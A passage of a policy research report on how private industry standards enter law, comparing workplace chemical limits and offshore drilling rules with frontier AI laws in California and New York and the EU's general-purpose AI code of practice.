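ACGIH is a private association, although its name sounds like that of a government body. Its first members were federal, state and local officials, and academics and industry consultants joined later. It never meant its threshold limit values (TLVs) to serve as law. The introduction to its list still states that TLVs are "not regulatory or consensus standards", and *The History and Biological Basis of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemical Agents* (Paustenbach, Cowan and Sahmel, 2011) explains that the association intended them for trained hygienists who would use their own judgement.

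The TLVs became law almost by accident. The Labor Department had written the 1968 list, which covered about 400 chemicals, into its safety rules for federal contractors. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 then allowed the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), for two years, to adopt national consensus standards and established federal standards without the usual rulemaking. The contractor rules had made the TLVs an established federal standard, though they were not consensus standards. In 1971 OSHA adopted nearly the whole list for American workplaces in general, without having to show that any single limit was safe.

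In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, Castleman and Ziem (1988) searched the explanations that ACGIH had published in 1986 for its limits on nearly 600 substances, looking for references to unpublished company letters, reports and telephone calls. They judged that unpublished company information was important for 89 limits and the only basis for another 15, together more than a sixth of the list. For 25 of the 89, ACGIH had not disclosed which company the source worked for. When New Jersey's health department asked 17 companies for the material, nine sent old documents or comments, while Dow Chemical, which was asked about 33 chemicals, sent nothing.

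ACGIH reported that a DuPont experiment testing an iron compound on six rats caused no deaths. DuPont's own report also recorded that all six rats had shrunken testicles. Castleman and Ziem could not determine whether DuPont had ever told the committee about that finding.

The companies also supplied committee members. V.K. Rowe, a Dow toxicologist, became a liaison member of the TLV committee in 1970, with his colleague Theodore Torkelson as alternate, and James Morgan of DuPont joined in 1972. The committee's minutes show that it gave them the main responsibility for documenting limits on their own employers' products. In their 1994 paper, Castleman and Ziem counted more than 40 Dow products that the committee had assigned to Torkelson. Herbert Stokinger, who chaired the committee, accepted this because government laboratories had little money and companies held most of the evidence. Companies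 shared so little of it voluntarily that in 1969 he called the chemical industry's contribution on new substances "pathetic". Hervey Elkins, a state health official who had served on the committee for many years, complained to Stokinger in 1975 that industry members often proposed limits well above those they applied in their own plants.

Vinyl chloride, used to make PVC plastic, is the clearest example of what companies could withhold. *Vinyl Chloride*, an account of the case, quotes a 1959 letter from Rowe to his counterpart at another manufacturer, B.F. Goodrich. Rowe was confident that breathing the permitted 500 parts per million (ppm) through a working week would cause appreciable injury, but added that "this opinion is not ready for dissemination yet". The 500 ppm limit became federal law in 1971. In 1974 newspapers reported the deaths of three workers at a Goodrich plant, and OSHA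 soon cut the limit to 1 ppm.

The count of 104 substances does not measure how many federal limits rested on unpublished data in 1971, because it comes from ACGIH's 1986 documentation and several of the letters and reports behind it date from the 1970s. Dow's and DuPont's employees also took up their drafting roles after the 1968 list was complete. Paustenbach and colleagues give a better idea of what that list was based on. Of 414 limits set up to 1968, 38% rested on industrial experience, 24% on analogy with other chemicals and 20% on long-term inhalation studies in animals. "Industrial experience" could mean sound evidence or only a company doctor's impression that nobody had complained.

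ACGIH rejected the criticism as inaccurate. The toxicologist Dennis Paustenbach defended the early committee members in a 1990 editorial, quoted in Hamilton (1996), *ACGIH*. He pointed out that they had published more than 50 papers on their methods and invited criticism, and he thought it absurd to treat people who had devoted themselves to preventing disease as pawns of industry. Robert Eckardt, a former physician at the oil company Esso, argued in *Letters to the Editor (1991)* that the limits were much better than nothing and that the committee had usually lowered them when it received good data.

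In their reply, Ziem and Castleman cited letters that Esso's doctors had sent to the TLV committee. One of Eckardt's colleagues had told Stokinger that the 200 ppm limit for the solvent toluene was too high, and Eckardt wrote to say the same eight years later. Both recommended 100 ppm, which ACGIH adopted in the early 1970s. The letters partly support both sides. Company doctors sometimes pressed for stricter limits, as the committee's defenders maintained, but the committee took well over a decade to act on their advice. The federal limit for toluene, which OSHA took from a parallel consensus standard of the same period, is still 200 ppm.

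Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, compared the limits with the studies of human exposure that ACGIH itself had cited, using 158 pairs of exposure levels and illness rates. The limits correlated poorly with the levels at which people fell ill, but surprisingly well with the levels already common in industry. This is probably the strongest evidence on the question, because it does not depend on anyone's motives or on which letters survived. It suggests that the committee often set limits at levels factories could readily achieve. That may have been a sensible starting point for guidance in the 1940s, when there was little else, but it is a poor basis for a legal limit that is supposed to protect health.

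The next edition of ACGIH's explanations for its limits, published from 1991, no longer cited the unpublished company material. According to Castleman and Ziem, however, ACGIH had rewritten the explanations without reviewing the limits. For 85% of the substances whose explanations it revised in 1991, nobody had re-examined the limit in the previous five years.

OSHA had meanwhile tried to update the law in one step. In January 1989 it issued a rule covering 376 substances and adopted the 1987 TLVs for about 350 of them. The Chemical Manufacturers Association supported the rule. The government's research institute on workplace safety thought the limits were too weak for 98 substances. It had also recommended limits for 42 others, but OSHA left those out because they had no TLV, so a private list was helping to determine which hazards OSHA regulated at all.

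Other industry groups sued, as did trade unions, which thought some of the limits too lax. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule because OSHA had treated hundreds of chemicals together. The court held that OSHA had to show, for each chemical, that the existing limit left workers at significant risk and that industry could feasibly meet the new one. The ruling did not affect the 1971 limits, which OSHA had adopted under a two-year window opened by Congress, without proof that they were safe, so those came back into force. To replace any of them, OSHA must now complete a separate rulemaking with its own evidence on health, technology and cost, which can take many years. It has done so for only a few dozen substances, so many of the 1971 limits are still in force.

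Companies can also use old limits in court. Castleman and Ziem describe a "TLV defense", in which a manufacturer argues that it could not have foreseen harm from exposures below the accepted limit. The defence does not always succeed. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that obeying a standard does not by itself fulfil an employer's legal duty if the employer knows the standard will not protect workers from a hazard.

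### Offshore drilling

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the main trade association of the American oil and gas industry, lobbies and writes technical standards. The Interior Department, which regulated drilling in federal waters, had for years adopted API's recommended practices as regulations. On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven men died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for nearly three months.

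In *Changing Business as Usual (2011)*, a chapter of its final report, the presidential commission that investigated the disaster acknowledged API's long-standing technical expertise but concluded that its reliability as a standard-setter for drilling safety was "compromised by its role as the industry's principal lobbyist and public policy advocate". One industry representative had told the commission that API's proposed standards increasingly set a "lowest common denominator" that almost every operator could easily meet. Because the Interior Department relied on API for its own rules, the commission found that these weaknesses had undermined the whole federal regulatory system.

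The commission's best documented example concerns a rule that API opposed. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring each operator to show that it had a complete system for managing the risks of its installation. From the early 2000s, American regulators tried to introduce something similar. API resisted, preferring voluntary recommended practices, although many of the companies concerned already worked under such systems in the North Sea. The Interior Department announced a mandatory rule only in September 2010, after the blowout and almost two decades after Britain. The rule made API's own recommended practice on safety management compulsory, though a few months earlier the same document had served as an argument against regulation.

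The evidence that API's standards contributed to the blowout itself is weaker. Federal rules had no meaningful requirements for cementing a well, or for the pressure test that should have warned the crew, and both went wrong at Macondo. But the commission put the immediate blame on decisions by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, and a regulator is responsible for the gaps in its own rules. The commission noted that between 2004 and 2009 offshore workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in American waters as in European ones. Many of the same companies operated in both, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to the nature of the business, though weather, the age of platforms and the mix of work may account for some of it.

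API's Erik Milito replied that the commission was "casting doubt on an entire industry" after reviewing a single incident, according to *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011) on the association's website. He also said that the industry had already taken significant steps in line with the commission's recommendations. One accident is weak evidence about hundreds of standards, but the commission also had API's record of opposing particular rules and statements about weak standards from people inside the industry.

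### Why the results differed

Congress, OSHA and the Interior Department all adopted private rules for the same reason: the rules were ready to use. That toy law kept changing while the chemical limits stayed the same is better explained by how the government could change the rules after adopting them. Section 106 set a timetable for toys and let the CPSC reject a revision or add to it. OSHA's one-off power to adopt private rules expired after two years, and every later improvement had to pass a test that had not applied to the original limits. The Interior Department could have written its own drilling rules at any time, but it had come to depend on the association that was arguing against them.

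Regulators also differed in what they could find out for themselves. The CPSC collects injury reports from a sample of hospital emergency departments, and a child who swallows a magnet usually falls ill within days. Cancers caused by arsenic or vinyl chloride may take decades to appear, and in the 1960s companies held most of the records that could have linked them to work. Drilling falls between the two. The commission counted 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009, so there were warnings, but none led to a spill on the scale of Macondo. The severe harms that AI laws address resemble blowouts and slow cancers more than toy injuries, since they are rare or have not happened yet, and developers hold most of the test results.

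Lobbying matters less here than the API case might suggest. A no-lobbying policy like the Frontier Model Forum's would remove the conflict of interest that the commission found in API. It would have made little difference to the TLV committee, whose leading members included government officials and which nobody accused of lobbying. Companies influenced the committee's limits through the data they supplied or withheld and through employees who drafted the documentation. An AI safety body that doesn't lobby could have similar influence over a technical threshold, particularly if only its members can measure what the threshold refers to.

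Money may also explain some of the difference. Meeting F963 cost the large toymakers little more than they were already spending, whereas a strict limit on vinyl chloride or a compulsory safety system on every platform threatened to be expensive. The toy arrangement may have worked smoothly mainly because no powerful company had much reason to fight it.

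## How did companies' own safety practices enter American AI law?

No American AI law names a private safety standard the way toy law names F963. The frontier AI laws of California and New York draw on industry practice more loosely, by requiring the largest developers to publish the kind of documents that several of them already published and to explain how they use outside standards, including "industry-consensus best practices". The Frontier Model Forum exists partly to write such practices down, so it could affect what companies do under these laws even if it did not influence the text.

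### Promises made in 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including the four that would found the Frontier Model Forum, made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the Biden White House. One was to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" through which they could develop and adopt shared standards for frontier AI safety. The four founders announced the Forum five days later. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying it would "play a vital role in coordinating best practices".

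Competitors seldom set up a joint body in five days, so the companies had probably planned this one already, and the White House may have been describing something it knew was coming. The published documents do not show who first suggested it, but they do show that the government publicly asked for a body to work on shared standards. That weakens any claim that the companies created one without the government's knowledge.

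Some of the other commitments resemble later legal duties. The companies promised to have inside and outside experts test models before release, to report publicly on what new models could and could not do, and to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Nobody faced a penalty for breaking these promises.

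The idea of a frontier AI framework came from what METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, called responsible scaling policies. METR set out the case for them in September 2023, and Anthropic published its own the same month. Under such a policy, a developer says in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards, and then tests for them. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. The Frontier Model Forum reported in April 2025 that 12 developers had published a framework. Six of them were Forum members.

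### What the Forum added

The Frontier Model Forum claims in its annual report to have "played a key role in pioneering" these frameworks, but the dates support a narrower claim. Its members wrote several of the earliest ones, but the Forum published its first brief on the subject, *Components of Safety Frameworks*, in November 2024, more than a year after METR and Anthropic had published the idea and six months after the Seoul summit. The Forum's own contribution was to compare companies' practices and describe a common version.

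The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs from October 2023 to July 2026, on subjects ranging from measuring the computing power used in training to the biological risks of AI agents. The Forum also published four technical reports between April and August 2025, on testing for dangerous capabilities, setting risk thresholds, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors, and a fifth, on cyber risks, in February 2026. When it announced the series, the Forum said it wanted to support the development of standards for frontier AI frameworks, and that common methods would let people compare one company's assurances with another's.

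A common method would make companies' safety frameworks easier to compare, since someone who reads twelve frameworks with twelve sets of terms can't easily tell which is strictest. But companies that write the method themselves are unlikely to include a step that one of them finds too expensive. Investigators of the Deepwater Horizon disaster heard about this "lowest common denominator" problem from the oil industry.

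Some of this material has gone directly to government. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) drew on its technical reports to advise the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was preparing a first draft of a standard on AI testing. In May 2026 the Forum published a brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Two days later, a NIST workshop used slides with the same title (NIST, 2026), which list the Forum's own information-sharing scheme as an agenda item. The slides were presumably the Forum's presentation, which would show that it has access to the staff who write federal guidance, but not that they adopted anything it proposed.

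All five public comments on the Forum's list went to federal bodies. The list has no comment on a state bill.

The Forum's newest product, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, has some of the features of a standard. It is a method for scoring jailbreaks, which are reproducible techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Assessors give each jailbreak separate scores for how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily someone could discover it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, anyone may comment on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026, and the Forum has not yet tested whether different assessors reach similar ratings. The Forum will consider the comments "in consultation with our members" but, unlike ASTM, has not promised to address each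 objection.

### INCITS 594

The Forum's reports are not consensus standards, but in 2026 INCITS opened a standards project on the same subject, INCITS 594, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. INCITS writes American standards for information technology and is accredited by the American National Standards Institute. A footnote in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) dates the project's listing to 14 May. The Institute's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academics and civil society to take part in June.

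ANSI did not say in its announcement who proposed the project. It quoted the chair of INCITS's AI committee and Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, who welcomed the standard. Twelve days earlier, Meserole had told Congress that the Forum was "contributing to standards efforts" and had cited INCITS 594 as an example of work to standardise frontier AI frameworks. In July he chaired a panel on the project at ANSI's annual summit, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The Forum clearly promoted INCITS 594, and it had wanted such a standard since at least April 2025. It may well have made the formal proposal too, but a member company or someone else on the committee may have done so instead.

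INCITS's general AI committee is responsible for INCITS 594. In November 2025, INCITS's *AI* named four officers, from CertientAI, Google, Accenture and Microsoft. An older list of participants, in INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, included Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia, Apple and IBM, as well as NIST, the Food and Drug Administration, the National Security Agency, two universities and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. These participants are a much broader group than the Forum's board. But both lists cover the whole committee, and the volunteers who draft INCITS 594 may be fewer and less varied, as ASTM's task groups often are. The committee also represents the United States in the international body that writes AI standards, so an American text could later become the starting point for an international one.

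INCITS 594 appears to be at an early stage. The programme for the July panel, ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), called the framework "newly approved", but in June ANSI had said a new effort "will develop" it. The listing also has "202x" in place of a publication year. The approval was therefore most likely for the project, with the text still to come. The programme also described the framework as "drawing on the risk management processes published by leading developers", so company practice is the declared starting point.

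### California's two bills

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, went well beyond company practice. Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to hire independent auditors and to be able to shut a model down completely. A new state board would have overseen the rules, and a first offence could have cost a developer 10% of what it had spent on computing power to train the model. OpenAI, Google and Meta publicly opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

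Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a working group on frontier models. In its June 2025 report, the group favoured transparency, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluation of developers' safety practices. It cited the tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about cancer, as a reason to make developers disclose their own risk assessments.

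Wiener had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, and in July 2025 he added transparency duties that followed much of the report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September, reports that, to address "opposition concerns", the bill had lost its requirement for independent audits from 2030. The revenue threshold for the fullest duties had risen from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. The state attorney general had also lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed the bill.

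The objection in Newsom's veto message also applies to the final law, which covers only models above a very high computing threshold and places most of its duties on companies with large revenues. The lighter burden explains his change of mind better than the scope does. As for the audits, officials recorded in the committee's analysis why the bill had changed, which a comparison of texts can't show. The analysis also gives critics a public-interest baseline that doesn't depend on Wiener's own wishes, because the governor's chosen experts had stressed independent evaluation. The amendment moved the bill away from that and towards what industry wanted. However, the analysis attributes the change to the bill's registered opponents, and the Frontier Model Forum was not one of them.

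### What the standards clause requires

California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how the company "approaches" ten matters. One is "Incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The others include risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, security and incident response.

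The clause requires an explanation and leaves the choice of standards to the developer. If a company writes in its framework that it tests its models as the Forum's report on capability assessments recommends, and then skips those tests, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, because SB 53 also obliges companies to comply with their own frameworks. If a second company writes that it has considered the published practices, finds them unsuitable and uses its own methods, it also seems to have met the duty to describe its approach. The law does not define "industry-consensus best practices" or assign any official to list them. Under a separate provision, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make their reports on new models match or exceed industry best practice.

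This is much weaker than incorporation by reference, but it may still have practical force. Courts treat industry standards as evidence of reasonable care, and a company that departs from well-known guidance has to say so publicly, so a lawyer may later read its explanation to a jury. Following a standard does not always protect a company. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, cites punitive damages cases in which manufacturers had complied with industry standards but had resisted safer designs for economic reasons or failed to warn of a danger they knew remained.

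Under the clause, the Forum's reports arguably count as industry-consensus best practices, since six leading developers agreed on them, and a finished INCITS 594 could count as a national standard. If the reports and the standard have similar content, a developer could cite both, and its framework would appear to rest on two independent authorities even though both started from the same companies' published processes.

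According to Fryc, 2026 bills in Illinois, Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska also used California's general terms without naming a standard, and some would have required developers to apply the standards as well as describe their approach. A New York bill on automated decisions would instead let the state attorney general decide which standards count, a question California leaves to each company.

### How much was already company practice

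Anthropic supported SB 53 in a letter reproduced in the committee's analysis. It said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and named its Responsible Scaling Policy and its system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and limits. The table shows whether that claim holds for each duty in the bill.

| Duty in SB 53 | Earlier company practice | What the law added |
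|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | Anthropic had one from 2023, and twelve developers had one by April 2025 | A fine for breaking one's own framework |
| Describe thresholds, tests and safeguards | The Forum listed all three as usual parts of a framework in April 2025 | Little |
| Describe the use of outside assessors | Some companies used them, by choice | A public explanation, with no duty to use any |
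| Publish a report with each new model | Several developers published system cards, sometimes late | A deadline, no later than release |
| Publish and justify changes to the framework | Companies changed frameworks when they chose | A 30-day deadline |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | The Forum's members had agreed to share threats and vulnerabilities with one another | Reports to government |
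| Send the state summaries of risks from models used inside the company | No common practice | A new duty |
| Protect employees who report catastrophic risks | Varied by company | Legal protection and an anonymous channel |

Anthropic's description therefore fits the framework and the model report, the centre of the law, but fits the duties to inform the state much less well. The law even accepts an ordinary system card as the required report if it contains the listed information.

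Two pieces of wording help test where the text came from. In its last weeks, the bill changed its name for the documents from "safety and security protocols" to "frontier AI frameworks". The Forum had used that exact term in the title of a technical report in June 2025, but Meta's own document was already called *Frontier AI Framework* by April. The drafters could have taken the name from either, or from general usage. The law's phrase "unreleased model weights" has a clearer origin, since it appears in the White House commitments, which predate the Forum by five days.

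### Who fought over SB 53

In California a bill's sponsors are the outside organisations that promote it and often help write it. SB 53 had three sponsors: the Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action and Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI. More than 50 organisations registered support. Some were safety groups that depend largely on donations, such as the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Policy and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Others had wider concerns, such as the state's labour federation, Common Sense Media and the University of California. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer on the list.

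The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress and three other business groups opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it. In a joint letter, they asked for more protection for trade secrets, a 60-day period to correct mistakes, and coverage of small developers with equally capable models. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to have the state treat developers as compliant if they had joined a comparable scheme, such as the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law allows the state's emergency office to recognise equivalent federal rules, which resembles part of OpenAI's request, but a senator worried about duplicate rules could have come up with the idea independently.

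Anthropic wanted SB 53, while a trade association representing three other Forum members was demanding changes. The Forum's directors come from all six companies, so it could hardly have taken a position on the bill, even without its policy against lobbying.

Most of the law can be traced to these open participants. Wiener and the sponsors wanted a frontier AI statute and had tried once before. The veto and the working group turned them towards transparency, and the trade associations' objections led to the removal of the audits and lower fines. Anthropic's letter showed legislators that a leading company could accept the result. If the Forum had never existed, the drafters would still have had nearly the same model to copy from the Seoul promises and the companies' published frameworks. The Forum may have helped to make that model look settled by describing a "growing consensus" in April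 2025, but nothing in the bill's record shows that a drafter relied on its reports.

Some people suspect the donor-funded groups and Anthropic instead. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. Critics can point to real connections. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in Anthropic, and the Forum's annual report also lists him as a donor to its AI Safety Fund. But Anthropic and the institute both supported the bill under their own names. SB 53 would also be an odd way to burden smaller rivals, because developers with revenue below $500 million do not have to write a framework. The business groups complained that the bill left small developers out.

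### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after the legislature agreed to replace much of the text with a version modelled on California's law.

| | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the fullest duties | Frontier developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
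| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Time allowed for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat offences | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

The most important provision lost was the ban on release, which applied regardless of what a developer had written in its own framework. Without it, New York's law is mainly a disclosure law, like California's. The two laws' requirements on outside standards are almost identical. Fryc notes that a New York developer must describe how it "handles" those standards, while a California developer must describe how it "approaches" them. New York kept a much shorter deadline for incident reports than California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027,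 and the state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Technology companies and investors had lobbied against the version the legislature passed. Hochul also had a respectable reason of her own for the rewrite, since one set of rules across two large states would be easier for everyone than two. Once California had turned company practice into a statute, a governor under pressure from industry could offer that statute as a compromise. The Forum's members could therefore get a law close to what they already did without a safety nonprofit approaching anyone in Albany.

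### Does it help to make existing practice compulsory?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) thinks these laws miss the main point, which is whether a developer's safety practices are adequate to the risks. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing or proposed law requires them to be. A company that has to follow only its own framework can write a weak one. The paper also says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each walked back or worked around their own commitments in the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this.

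The case for laws like SB 53 starts from the same history. Anthropic argues in its letter that, without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. If every large developer has to publish a framework and a model report, no company gains an advantage by stopping. The threat of a fine also makes it easier for companies to keep their safety staff and testing budgets. This is a stronger argument for the law than saying it asked for little that was new, because voluntary practice had already begun to slip.

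Two examples from 2025 show the limits of this protection. In March, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, then published one some weeks later after criticism. In April, OpenAI revised its framework to let it adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. SB 53 now forbids large developers to deploy a new frontier model without a report, so a delay like Google's would probably break the law unless the company could show that it had released the model only for testing. OpenAI's change would be lawful. The company would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but nobody could reject the justification. The law is therefore better at stopping companies from abandoning disclosure than at stopping them from lowering their own standards. It may even encourage vague frameworks, since vague commitments are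 harder to break.

How much this matters depends on how good existing practice is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks that followed the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. SaferAI chose the criteria itself, and aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from, so a low score does not prove that a framework is unsafe. But the scores suggest that "industry-consensus best practices" could be a modest target even for a company that followed all of them.

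Federal proposals now usually start from frontier AI frameworks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill from July, uses the term and repeats California's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also provides for licensed private bodies to review whether a framework is adequate, which is closer to ARI's position than the state laws are. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In October, the White House returned to voluntary promises with a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes it as a path towards self-regulation.

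In an August 2026 blueprint, ARI proposed that a regulator set minimum standards that every published framework must meet. This would close the gap that OpenAI's revision illustrates, because a company could no longer lower its safeguards below that minimum. Who writes the technical guidance would also matter more. The regulator would need to decide which tests are good enough and which thresholds are too high, and the Forum has published the most detailed answers to many of those questions. If INCITS finishes its standard first, federal policy would also push the regulator towards using it, since agencies must normally prefer a consensus standard to one they write themselves.

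## Who shaped Europe's code for general-purpose AI?

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a company that places a general-purpose model on the European market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as carrying systemic risk, must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not settle how much testing is enough or whether outsiders must do any of it. Those questions went to a code of practice, so the people who wrote the code had a large say in what the law requires in practice.

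The code is voluntary, but until harmonised standards exist for general-purpose AI models, providers may rely on it to show that they meet their duties. It carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard, which creates a presumption of compliance. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*. But the European Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories keep to the code, while companies that do not sign must convince it of their compliance by other means. Most large developers therefore had good reason to sign the code and to care about its wording.

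### How the drafting worked

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, appointed thirteen experts to write the code, starting in September 2024. The experts included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The experts led four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. Euronews (2025) reported that about 1,000 participants could comment through plenary sessions and workshops. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The Act's deadline was 2 May 2025, but the final text appeared on 10 July.

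Model providers also met separately with the chairs. The Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl published the main account of these meetings, *Coded for Privileged Access*, in April 2025. The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations from the more than 1,000 parties that had expressed interest. It invited a much smaller group to the provider workshops. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees, which included all six members of the Frontier Model Forum.

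The other 350 or so organisations worked under tighter limits. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, where other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally took up the ten most popular. They could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meetings. Sources told the two groups that the AI Office had promised to circulate minutes of the provider workshops but had not. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft, and Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 recalled officials saying that only minor changes were still possible.

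In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, but attending a plenary where nobody can speak gives much less influence than attending a workshop with the person drafting the text.

The unequal access had a legal basis. The Act allows the AI Office to invite model providers and national authorities to help draw up a code, and gives civil society, academics and other companies only a supporting role. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the two groups that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Office had included civil society without having to. A common practical argument for the arrangement was that only the developers could say whether a proposed test would work on an unreleased model.

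Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, relied on interviews, several of them anonymous, and on lobby papers they had obtained. The Commission had not answered their questions by the time they published. Their account of who attended which meetings is detailed and consistent with the Act's division of roles. It cannot show what the companies said in the workshops, because the minutes are not public.

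They also examined the contractors who helped the AI Office run the process, namely the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works closely with several model providers. CEPS's corporate members, who paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Insiders said the contractors prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments before these reached the drafters. Someone who summarises hundreds of comments can affect which ones influence the drafters, though no one has pointed to a comment that the contractors distorted or left out.

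Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. The two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025).

### What changed between the drafts

Copyright produced the hardest lobbying, and the changes there are the easiest to follow. The safety duties changed too, though less dramatically.

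| Duty | Earlier drafts | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Check training data obtained from others for copyright problems | Second draft: carry out "copyright due diligence". Third draft: make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information | No separate measure |
| Prevent output that infringes copyright | Third draft: make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Use proportionate technical safeguards to prevent it, and forbid infringing uses in the terms of use |
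| Bring in outside evaluators | Third draft: obtain independent assessments of systemic risk, including tests of the model | Obtain independent tests of the model, with exceptions |
| Publish safety documents | Third draft: publish information where this is necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk | Publish summaries of the framework and model report, on the same condition |

The March version weakened the duty to check other people's datasets, and the July version dropped it. Google and Microsoft had objected to the duty in lobby papers on the second draft, arguing that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter. The March version of the duty on infringing output satisfied many of the companies' demands, but the July version was firmer, so the drafting did not move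 steadily towards industry's position.

The final code kept outside evaluation but narrowed it. The third draft covered independent assessment of systemic risk, which could include reviewing a company's reasoning and safeguards as well as testing its model. The final code requires only the tests. A company can skip them if its model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and properly but found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable while few organisations can do the work, but it gives companies little reason to help more of them become qualified. A nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that technology companies had resisted external evaluation, though far less than the copyright measures.

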